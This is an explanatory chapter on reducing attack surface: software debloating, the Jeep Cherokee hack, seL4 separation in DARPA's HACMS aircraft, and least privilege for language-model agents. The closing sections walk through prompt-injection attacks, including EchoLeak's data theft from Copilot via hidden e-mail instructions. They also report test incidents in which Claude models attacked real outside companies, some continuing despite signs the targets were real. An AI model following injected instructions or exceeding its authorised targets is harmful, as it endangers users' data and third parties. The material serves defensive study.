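Java tools have a further difficulty, because a Java program can work out the name of the code it needs to load while it is running. Klauke and colleagues tested three tools on 59 small examples covering 13 language features. All three removed needed code from the examples that load code by name. When the researchers ran the 13 files that had lost needed code, nine crashed. The other four kept running but behaved differently, which is more dangerous because people may not notice.

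The largest comparison, by Brown and colleagues, covered ten tools and 20 programs written in C and C++. Two of the tools came from the researchers' own companies. On the ten more complicated programs, only 22% of attempts produced a version that could still do its job. Across all 20 programs, 90 trimmed versions passed this stage. The researchers then gave the original and trimmed versions the same inputs and compared the results. They found errors or crashes in 25 of the trimmed versions. Another 39 still contained functions that the tool should have removed. That left

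90 − 25 − 39 = 26

successes out of 200 combinations of tool and program, or 13%.

Most of the successes came from the two tools that remove only library functions a program never calls, which succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. The tools that try to remove features succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. Removing features is harder because, unlike removing uncalled functions, it depends on what users will want to do as well as on facts about the program.

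### Whether less code means fewer attacks

A debloated program that works correctly may be no harder to attack than the original. Many researchers measured the security benefit of debloating by counting gadgets, the kind of code snippets that Checkoway and colleagues used against the AVC Advantage, and took a lower count as a sign of a smaller attack surface.

Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, checked this measure in 21 trials. They trimmed four programs to three different degrees with CARVE, a tool they had developed, and nine other programs with Chisel. The number of gadgets fell in every trial. But at least a third of the gadgets that remained were new, and in ten trials new ones were the majority. (The paper's text says 12, but the figures in its table give ten.)

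New gadgets appear because removing source code changes how the compiler arranges the rest. Brown and Pande removed eight lines from one function of libcurl, a library for transferring data, and the compiler then merged three blocks of instructions into one and reordered them. Of the gadgets that begin at the start of an instruction, two remained, one disappeared and two new ones appeared. Starting partway through an instruction, as in the voting-machine attack, produced yet another set of gadgets.

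An attacker needs gadgets for certain kinds of operation, such as adding numbers or loading a value, and one good gadget of each kind may be enough. Brown and Pande therefore counted how many of the 11 kinds needed for a practical attack were available. In their most heavily trimmed version of libcurl, the number of gadgets fell by 40%, which alone would have made it look much safer, but the number of available kinds rose from nine to ten.

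They proposed three other measures as well:

- how easy the remaining gadgets are to combine without side effects;
- whether the program contains rare gadgets for special jobs, such as giving commands to the operating system;
- how many gadgets stay in their original places.

The last measure gave the best results. In 19 of the 21 trials no gadget stayed in place, and in the other two almost none did. An attack written for the original program would therefore probably fail against the trimmed one. This helps most if different users trim the program differently, because otherwise an attacker can write a new attack for the version everybody uses.

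The later comparison by Brown and colleagues found the same benefit but little improvement on the other gadget measures. Trimmer added an average of 3.5 kinds of operation that an attacker could use to the four most complicated programs. Trimmer and OCCAM also made some programs depend on extra libraries, although both tools are meant to remove code.

Another measure is the number of known security flaws a tool removes. Klauke and colleagues cite several studies in which debloating removed flaws from a project's libraries. Brown and colleagues reply that installing a corrected version is usually easier and safer than debloating. Debloating helps against undiscovered flaws only if they were in the removed code, and nobody can check whether they were.

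Log4j is a partial exception to the first argument, because some organisations could not upgrade and had to delete the look-up file instead. It also shows how large the second kind of benefit could be, since anyone who had removed the look-up before December 2021 would have avoided the main flaw without knowing it existed. Gadget counts would not have reflected this benefit, because the attack did not use gadgets.

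### Refusing a function and removing it later

A debloating tool probably would not have removed the look-up safely. Any message could trigger it, so a tool that keeps all the code a program might reach would probably have kept it. A tool guided by test runs would have removed it if no test included a look-up, but might also have removed error handling that no test triggered. The developers who finally removed the feature had better information, because they knew what it was for and had searched for people who used it.

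The decision was much easier in July 2013, when nothing depended on Ko's code yet. The Log4j team could have declined it, or accepted it only for configuration files, which would have given Ko everything the request described. The review board concluded that someone with the right security experience could have recognised the danger then. The volunteers lacked the resources for such a review, and Apache's developers told the board that automated security tests would not have found the flaw.

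Before removing a function that other people have built on, developers have to find out who needs it and what else relies on its code. Ariane 5's engineers had similar reasons for leaving the alignment function alone. But careful people can remove a lot of code. Bilal and colleagues cut the web server nginx by hand from 80,357 lines to 34,956, and it could still send ordinary web pages. They needed several passes through each program and had to understand the purpose of every block.

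Even careful people could remove little code from sed, a program that edits text. When Bilal and colleagues kept only the option that runs a user-supplied script, 92% of the code remained. A script can use almost any of sed's functions, so almost all of them were needed.

Programmers can also prepare for features to be removed while they write a program. With CARVE, they mark which lines belong to which feature and can supply replacement code, such as a proper error message, to run if someone removes the feature. This takes extra work, and they have to update the marks as the program changes.

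Log4j's developers have since moved the JNDI look-up into a separate module in Log4j 3, so a program contains it only if the program's developers add it.

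## A hacked Jeep and a helicopter that resisted: separating controls from everything else

Log4j's developers could remove look-ups from messages because hardly anyone used them. Drivers want maps, music and phone calls in their cars, so carmakers can rarely remove them. They can instead separate these features from controls such as the brakes. Separation means dividing a system so that a fault or an intruder in one part cannot affect another.

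Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, count between 30 and 100 small computers in a typical car. Many are narrow. One keeps the wheels from locking when the driver brakes, for example, and another levels the headlamps. The computers send each other short messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus.

In 2010, Tadayoshi Kohno, Stefan Savage and their colleagues showed that someone who plugged into a car's diagnostic socket could replace the software on every controller. Critics replied that anyone with that access could just as well cut a cable. A year later the researchers got in without touching the car, through its mobile connection, its Bluetooth link and a specially prepared song on a CD. In *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, Pike (2016) notes that almost all the flaws they found were where one organisation's code met another's. Bishop had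 warned about interfaces for the same reason.

### The Jeep Cherokee

Unlike the 2010 and 2011 studies, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) named the car. Valasek and Miller had compared the designs of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it offered many ways in, had a simple internal network and could steer and brake by computer.

The Jeep's entertainment unit combined a radio, navigation, Wi-Fi and a mobile connection, and it was connected to both of the car's networks. One network served comforts such as the heated seats, and the other carried messages for the steering, brakes and transmission. Valasek and Miller got into the unit over the mobile network. A second chip handled messages to the controllers, so they had to replace that chip's software before they could send any.

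In July 2015 they demonstrated the attack on a reporter from *Wired* magazine, who was driving on a highway. They changed the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers, and then disabled the transmission, so that the car slowed to a crawl, according to Fisher and colleagues.

The steering and brakes were harder to control. Most controllers ignored the powerful messages meant for mechanics if the car was going faster than about 5 to 10 miles an hour. When the brake controller received false commands that contradicted the genuine ones, it switched off automatic collision braking instead of carrying them out. Valasek and Miller could get round such checks at low speed but made little effort to do so at high speed, so their work does not show that the checks are a firm limit.

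Each controller had a narrow job, but the controllers were linked to a general-purpose computer that strangers could reach, and that link was the added scope. Parts of the link existed for good reasons. For example, the steering controller accepted commands from the network because automatic parking requires it.

The entertainment unit ran QNX, an operating system that keeps its kernel, the most privileged part, very small. A kernel can enforce only the boundaries that designers set, so the small kernel did not stop attackers who came in through a service left open to the mobile network and then used a connection that the car's designers had provided.

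Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, released a software update on 16 July. The mobile carrier closed off long-range access on 22 July, according to Fiat Chrysler's recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*). The next day the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA. By July 2017 it had fixed 1,397,612 of 1,416,832, almost 99% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*, 2017).

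The update made the car block incoming internet connections, applying the principle of least functionality after the fact. It could not change the wiring, so the radio remained connected to both networks.

### Rebuilding a drone and a helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA had already begun a programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), to find out whether engineers could build vehicles that resist such attacks. Its researchers worked on a small four-rotor drone and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

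DARPA hired professional attackers (a red team) and gave them six weeks with the original vehicles, all the documents and the source code. The attackers connected to the drone in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They broke into the Little Bird within an hour, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

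The researchers first rewrote most of the drone's software, about 80,000 lines. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a new language that rules out common memory errors and is deliberately unable to express some computations. Pike, whose team built the autopilot, recommends such languages because tools can check properties of their programs that Rice's theorem shows no tool can check for every program. The team also proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. After another six weeks, the red team had not broken in.

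Few manufacturers can afford to rewrite everything, so in the next phase the researchers kept some software they did not trust. Each aircraft now had two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable and moved its controls, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and ran a camera.

A small kernel called seL4 kept the mission computer's programs in separate compartments, one of which ran the camera software on ordinary Linux. On the drone, a component checked the encryption of messages from the ground and passed only genuine commands to the flight computer. The Linux compartment could exchange messages with this component but could not read its memory, which held the encryption keys, and had no other route to the flight computer.

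The red team then received something that a real attacker would have to win first, full control of the Linux compartment.

| Test | What the attackers had | What they achieved | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, documents and source code | Took over the drone in flight and broke into the Little Bird | |
| Rewritten drone | The same | No break-in | Disrupt the drone by radio |
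| Both aircraft with seL4 | The same, plus full control of Linux | Destroyed the camera software | Leave the compartment or disturb the flight |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems | Affect safe flight |

In the last of these tests, the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Two test pilots were on board (DARPA, 2025), which shows how confident the programme was in the result.

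The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from seL4. The researchers had also rewritten important components and added checks on every message, and the flight software ran on a separate computer. On the Little Bird, the flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because outsiders could reach that computer only through the mission computer.

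The researchers decided in advance to exclude radio jamming, faulty hardware and, in the early phases, physical access from the tests. They also chose to treat every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, so somebody who stole an operator's credentials could still crash it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) described a kind of attack that still threatens drones built in this way.

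### Dividing an existing program

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, with some help from the researchers. The original mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, explains how to divide such a program without rewriting it from scratch.

The engineers first put the whole program, together with Linux, inside one seL4 compartment. This alone added no security, because an intruder would still find everything in the same place. They then split the program among several compartments, each with its own copy of Linux, and allowed only the messages that the parts needed to exchange. Finally, they replaced the most important parts with small components that did not need Linux, and left the camera software unchanged.

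Debloating tools have to work out which lines of code a program needs, and they often get it wrong. The engineers had to decide only which parts needed to communicate. If they allowed too little communication, something would stop working and they would notice. They could also leave unneeded code in the camera compartment, where it could do little harm. But each further division meant more messages and more rewriting, so they had to decide when to stop dividing.

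### What the seL4 proof covers

An ordinary kernel contains device drivers, file systems and network software, and a mistake in any of them can expose the whole machine. The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code in 2018. seL4 has about 10,000 because its designers left out everything that could run as a separate program with fewer privileges, which greatly reduces the trusted computing base.

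A program on seL4 can use a resource, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program, only if it holds a "capability" for it. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, of one resource and what the holder may do with it. The drone's camera software could not send commands directly to the flight computer because nobody had given it a capability for a channel to that computer.

seL4's developers proved mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification says. They also proved that a correctly configured system stops any component from reading or changing another's data without permission. A further proof compares the finished machine code with the source code, so a mistake by the compiler cannot slip in unnoticed. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists attacks that the kernel therefore rules out within itself, including the return-oriented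 programming that defeated the AVC Advantage voting machine.

Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. The developers spent nine more improving their tools. The first full proof had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If the amount of code is a fair guide to that size, a Linux kernel 2,600 times as long would need

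2,600² × 11 ≈ 74 million person-years.

If someone could divide the same code into 2,600 pieces and verify each one separately, the total would be

2,600 × 11 = 28,600 person-years.

This second figure is too optimistic, since the pieces would need extra specifications for the connections between them. It also depends on a guarantee that the pieces cannot interfere with one another in unexpected ways, which seL4 provides. So separation makes it practical to check a large system's important parts without checking the rest.

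The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and that the code that starts the machine and a small amount of assembly code are correct. The specification may also omit something that users expect. Le Lann made a similar point about Ariane 5, where a proof would have left out the new trajectory.

Such assumptions can hide bugs, as tests of another verified program showed. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs that they had found by feeding randomly generated programs to many compilers. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in a part that the proof did not yet cover and in its description of the hardware. They spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong results from the verified part and found none, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

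### How many Linux flaws a small kernel would have stopped

seL4's proof concerns one kernel, and the HACMS tests concerned two aircraft. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure the benefit more widely. They took all 115 flaws in the Linux kernel that a public database rated as critical in late 2017, meaning at least 9 out of 10 on a standard scale of severity. For each one they asked what would have happened in an imaginary system with all the functions of Linux, running as separate programs on a small kernel.

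They judged each flaw by its effect on an imaginary application that contains no bugs and needs a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers classified every flaw independently, and the third settled their disagreements. They excluded three flaws for lack of information, leaving 112.

| Effect of the small-kernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger, even without a proof | 33 | 29% |
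| Removes it only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Lets an attacker stop one service but not read or change data | 19 | 17% |
| Still lets an attacker read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| Makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless accessories. Linux runs this driver inside the kernel, so an attacker could use the flaw to take over the computer. If the driver had run as a separate program, it could have done little more than exchange messages with the Wi-Fi software. Another flaw was in how Linux managed memory on some Nexus phones. Any kernel has to manage memory itself, so only a proof that the code was correct would have ruled out the mistake.

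A flaw in a touchscreen driver would have been just as serious on seL4. The driver needed a connection that also led to the chip holding the phone's startup software, and the phone did not check that software's signature. An attacker could use the flaw to replace the startup software and gain control before the kernel started. This resembles the Jeep, where a useful connection also led to something far more important.

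Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical, and that a verified kernel would have removed 40% entirely. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. But the largest group of flaws would still have exposed or damaged some data, so the 40% figure is more useful for many users.

The study has other weaknesses that this margin does not reflect. The system is imaginary, and the researchers did not count the flaws its own drivers and file systems would have. They also assumed that the application encrypts its files and network traffic to protect itself from the services it uses, but acknowledged that most existing applications are less well protected. Heiser had a professional interest in the result, although the published table lets others check how every flaw was classified.

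The researchers' data support the claim that separating a kernel's functions would have limited the damage from most of its worst known flaws. The data do not establish their broader claim that the design of systems like Linux is "a root cause of the majority of compromises", because the researchers examined flaws rather than actual break-ins, many of which start with a stolen password or a deceived employee.

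### Speed, shared hardware and necessary links

Early small kernels were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on an operating system based on one. When a program on Linux opens a file, the processor switches into the kernel and back. With a small kernel, it also has to switch to the file-system program and back.

In a talk, Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated the cost for a program that makes 61,000 requests a second. If each needs two round trips of 1,000 processor cycles, a core running at 3 billion cycles a second loses

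2 × 61,000 × 1,000 ÷ 3,000,000,000 ≈ 4%

of its time. This is a rough calculation by an advocate of small kernels, but the flight tests point the same way. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser estimated that a verified kernel like seL4 costs two to three times as much as a similar one built with ordinary quality checks. Heiser now adds that such a kernel costs no more than other software that must meet the strictest standards. The expense makes sense mainly for code that many products can share.

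Compartments on one computer also share its hardware. A program can sometimes change bits in another program's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells, an attack called Rowhammer. A program may also learn another compartment's secrets by timing its own operations, since their speed can depend on what that compartment is doing. seL4's proofs do not rule out either problem, because they hold only if the hardware works correctly, and they do not cover timing. A second computer, which both aircraft used for flight control, avoids much of this sharing but adds weight and cost.

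A harder problem is that compartments often have to communicate to be useful. On the Little Bird, the camera helped with navigation, so the mission software had to accept data from the least trustworthy part of the system. seL4 could ensure that only data came through that channel, but not that the data were correct, so the mission software checked them before using them.

The engineers also added a small monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. Like a reactor's backup protection channel, it does not need to identify what has gone wrong. A car is harder to protect this way because it has no boundary that is safe to enforce in all circumstances. Automatic emergency braking must be able to stop the car suddenly, and a false command to do so on a motorway could cause a crash.

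Pike advises designers to keep such connections simple and to separate maintenance from normal operation. The drone's original autopilot let its owner install new software by radio, which was convenient but let an attacker do the same. The rebuilt drone still had a weakness, according to Pike, because the engineers assembled its carefully checked software with Make, a general-purpose tool with 25,000 lines of unverified code.

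### Rules and products in 2026

Cars must now meet security rules that did not exist when Valasek and Miller chose the Jeep. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which is in force in the European Union, covers the approval of a vehicle's cyber security and the manufacturer's system for managing it. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last revised in May 2026, lists the vehicles covered, including cars, goods vehicles and any trailer with at least one electronic controller. A companion regulation, No. 156, covers software updates.

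Regulators are still working out which equipment needs a full assessment. A proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), would exempt ordinary household or office equipment connected to the vehicle only for power, as well as other equipment if the manufacturer can show that the risk is negligible. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was reviewing how the rules should treat vehicles that one company starts building and another finishes.

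seL4 itself has moved beyond research aircraft. Heiser reports that the Chinese company NIO has sold electric cars that use it since 2024, and that it also runs in national security systems and in equipment for communication between aircraft and the ground. At a hackers' conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody managed to. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of the kernel into its mission software for drones.

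The proofs do not yet cover all of these uses. As of March 2026, they applied only when the kernel ran on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several. They also did not cover a newer version that limits how much processor time each program can take, a limit that matters when safety-critical and ordinary software share a computer. Heiser expected the proof for that version in 2027.

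seL4 is also difficult to use, because it comes without a file system, network software or drivers. Most successful products so far have needed help from its creators or their former students. Heiser's group is trying to change this with LionsOS, a set of small components that developers can combine for one particular device. Its driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. Developers can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own compartment, but Heiser advises against doing this for any device on which safety depends.

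## Language-model agents given more access than their task needs

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents it reads as one long text, and any part of that text can affect what it writes next. It has no separate channel that carries data and no commands, like the one that the engineers who rebuilt the Little Bird helicopter could give its camera software.

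A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, e-mail or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

Suppose a company wants to sort its incoming e-mail into five folders. The task is narrow, because the input is one message and the output is one of five names. An easy way to automate it is to connect an agent to an employee's mail account and instruct it to sort the messages. But the agent can then also read years of old messages, send new ones and delete anything, and the instruction does not remove these abilities. The same model can also follow instructions in other text to translate, write programs or draft a contract. The company has given a narrow job to a general system, much as voting-machine makers put a counting program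 on a general-purpose computer.

### Instructions hidden in the mail

Prompt injection occurs when a language model wrongly follows instructions in the material it is processing. An outsider can try it on the e-mail sorter just by sending a message.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compare prompt injection with the older trick of hiding commands in a database query. A program can defend against that trick by checking the input against a fixed format, but natural language has none, so LangSec's advice to check each input completely before using it is hard to follow. For example, "Please send the figures to Anna" is a normal sentence in a legitimate e-mail, but an agent could also carry it out as an instruction.

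Developers can train models to resist such instructions, or use filters to look for them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that these methods make attacks harder but point out that they guarantee nothing. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious messages, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

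1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A filter this good would be valuable against accidents, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version works.

### Taking away one ability at a time

The damage from a malicious message depends on what the agent can do after reading it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, that reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with an instruction to collect private e-mails and forward them. The theft requires all three abilities, so removing any one prevents it.

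| Ability removed | How to remove it | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outsiders' messages | Open mail only from trusted senders | The instruction never reaches the model | Someone may take over a trusted sender's account |
| Reading private data | Use an account that contains nothing private | The agent has nothing to steal | The agent may send spam |
| Sending data | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The attacker receives nothing | The agent may give the user a false summary |

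Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The third ability includes changing things, such as deleting files, as well as sending data. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and says it does not replace least privilege or protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

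Deciding which recipients to trust can be difficult. A developer might let an assistant write freely to the user's colleagues because this keeps data inside the company. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that an attacker could then make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore a security warning.

The sorter needs far less access than Email-Bot. It has to read each new message and move it to a folder, but it does not need to read old messages or send mail. If it can do neither, a malicious message could do little more than cause it to put mail in the wrong folder.

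### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read the user's e-mail and any file the user could open, but it could not send e-mail, so it seemed to lack the third ability in Meta's rule.

The attacker sent an employee an e-mail that looked like ordinary business mail but contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that e-mail along with other documents. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of a picture and included the picture in its answer. The employee's software loaded the picture automatically, which sent the address and the information in it to the attacker. As with FORCEDENTRY, the victim did not have to click on anything.

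Microsoft had defences against each stage. One filter checked for malicious instructions, but the researchers worded theirs like a request to a human colleague. Another removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but missed one way of writing them. The software also loaded pictures only from an approved list of addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from anywhere on request, so unapproved addresses could still be reached through it.

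The picture feature let Copilot send data, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. A developer who checked only Copilot's list of tools would have missed this, so developers applying the Rule of Two also have to examine what other software does with the model's answers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak therefore shows that an outsider could have stolen data this way from a widely used product, but not how often such thefts happen. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, which makes Copilot safer but may cause it to miss relevant information.

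### Designs that limit what a message can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a fully general agent reliably safe with today's kind of language model. They propose six designs for agents that can do only certain kinds of work. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates a customer's request into one of a few prepared actions, such as showing a link to the last order. It never sees the result, so instructions hidden in the order data cannot affect it. But the agent can handle only requests that the programmers anticipated.

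A plan-then-execute agent can do more. It chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted material. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan is:

read today's calendar  
write an e-mail to John Doe

An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or recipient, but it can change the e-mail's contents, so John Doe might receive a false schedule. Some actions that seem harmless are also risky in combination. For example, an agent whose plan allows it to find and move files could be tricked into moving confidential ones to a shared folder.

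A third design, map-reduce, fits the e-mail sorter. A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no. If the task is to find this month's invoices, for example, each copy checks one file, and another part of the system collects the files marked "yes". A malicious file can cause the model to mark it wrongly as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats the other files. In the sorter, each copy would return one of five folder names, and ordinary software would reject any other answer.

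Some tasks need longer answers from untrusted text. For these, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a dual-model design in 2023, in which one model has tools but never reads untrusted text and another reads the text but has no tools. If the second model finds an address in an e-mail, ordinary software stores it under a label such as VAR. The first model can then request a message to VAR without seeing the address, which the software fills in when it sends the message.

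Separating the models keeps hidden instructions away from the model with the tools, but VAR may still contain the attacker's address. The other model may also produce false or harmful text, which the system then sends. The separation therefore protects the choice of actions better than the information used in them.

In the fifth design, code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program before it reads any data. The sixth, context minimisation, protects against a malicious request from the user. For instance, a shop's chatbot can turn a customer's question into a database search, then delete the question, including any demand for a huge discount, before writing its answer.

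### CaMeL and the price of security

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that combines the dual-model and code-then-execute designs. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every use of a tool against written rules.

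For the request to John Doe, the program might be:

schedule = read today's calendar  
message = ask the model without tools to format schedule  
send message to John Doe

The user named the recipient, and the message's contents came from the calendar. If a rule allowed calendar data to go only to people the user has named, CaMeL would send this message. If the user had instead asked it to send the schedule to whoever requested it that morning, the address would have come from an e-mail. Under the same rule, CaMeL would then stop the message or ask the user to confirm it.

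Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as e-mail and banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without these protections. The difference is

84 − 77 = 7 percentage points,

or about one in twelve of the tasks that the unprotected agent could do. That is a modest price for a company with confidential files, although it may be higher for work that differs from these tasks.

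"Provable" means only that untrusted text cannot change the program or get around the rules. The rules may still be wrong, and a summary of an e-mail may still be false.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because even the restricted version has features that make it hard to work out where a program's data might go before it runs. The paper still argues that CaMeL has an advantage over limiting an agent to certain kinds of network traffic. If the agent is allowed to send e-mail, such a limit can't be used to separate legitimate messages from those containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can take into account where the data came from.

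### Least privilege for agents in 2026

Later researchers have tried to reduce what an agent can do at each step of its work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which developers can apply least privilege. For an e-mail assistant, they could limit:

- which tools the model can see at all;
- whether it may use a tool at the current step;
- the details of each request, such as the recipient of a message;
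- how much data a tool returns, for example one message instead of the whole inbox;
- what the assistant can allow a second agent to do on its behalf.

A developer who works only at the first level may leave large gaps, because a tool for sending e-mail can send anything to anyone.

Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test in which the ordinary tools could do the job but each returned a temporary error the first time. These errors made agents more likely to turn to the powerful tools instead of trying again.

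According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools*, earlier researchers found that instructing agents to use the least powerful tool helped only a little once errors had accumulated. Labelling each tool with its level of access worked better, and combining the label with the instruction worked better still. Irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect, so the improvement came from the information in the labels. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to keep trying weaker tools and use a more powerful one only as a last resort.

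These methods change what a model tends to choose, but an attacker who gets past the training can still use the powerful tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, which treats every tool the model can see as power the agent already has and reveals a risky tool only when the task requires it and the agent is authorised to use it.

### Whether useful agents need broad access

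The main objection to these limits is that people want agents for work they cannot fully describe in advance. Someone who asks an assistant to arrange a trip may not know whether it will need a calendar, a passport number or a payment card. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges that agents are valuable because they can adapt, and that this tempts developers to connect every tool at the start.

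One reply is that an agent rarely needs all its access at the same time. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. Even if it has read a malicious web page, it can no longer send anything out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* similarly proposes letting agents gain access as they work, with stronger checks for more consequential changes.

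*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a security company's finding that accounts on cloud computing services used only 1% of their permissions. Administrators could probably remove many of the unused permissions without anyone noticing, but some may matter in an emergency, as Voyager's spare memory did.

Other tasks need all three of the abilities in Meta's rule at once. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to reply to an e-mail with whatever information the sender wants, using other recent messages. The assistant has to read the outsider's e-mail, search the user's private messages and send some of what it finds to the outsider.

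The usual safeguard is to have the user approve the reply. This is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user can miss stolen data encoded in invisible characters, and a tired user may approve anything. Meta also accepts that approval does not suit agents that work in the background.

The objection is therefore right about some tasks, but it does not justify giving the same access to an agent that only sorts mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring how many attacks a restriction prevents, how often it blocks legitimate work, and how much effort it requires from users. A system that refuses almost every request could look excellent if judged only by the attacks it prevents.

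### Tests with an open internet connection

An agent with too much access can do damage even when no outsider is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the findings of the company's July review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

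In Anthropic's tests, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But an outside company, Irregular, had built the environment with a mistake that left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, after finding test records that the first search had missed.

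| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
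| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this in the same depth, but reports that the model had been unable to abort its task |

The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did. The false instruction may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instructions also did not specify which computers the models were allowed to attack. The test required network access only to the fictional target, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

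In July Anthropic attributed the incidents more to how the tests were run than to the models. It withdrew that explanation in September after further study found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

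Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so their figures may not predict how these models would act on the real internet. Even so, 30% is far too high to rely on the model's judgement alone.

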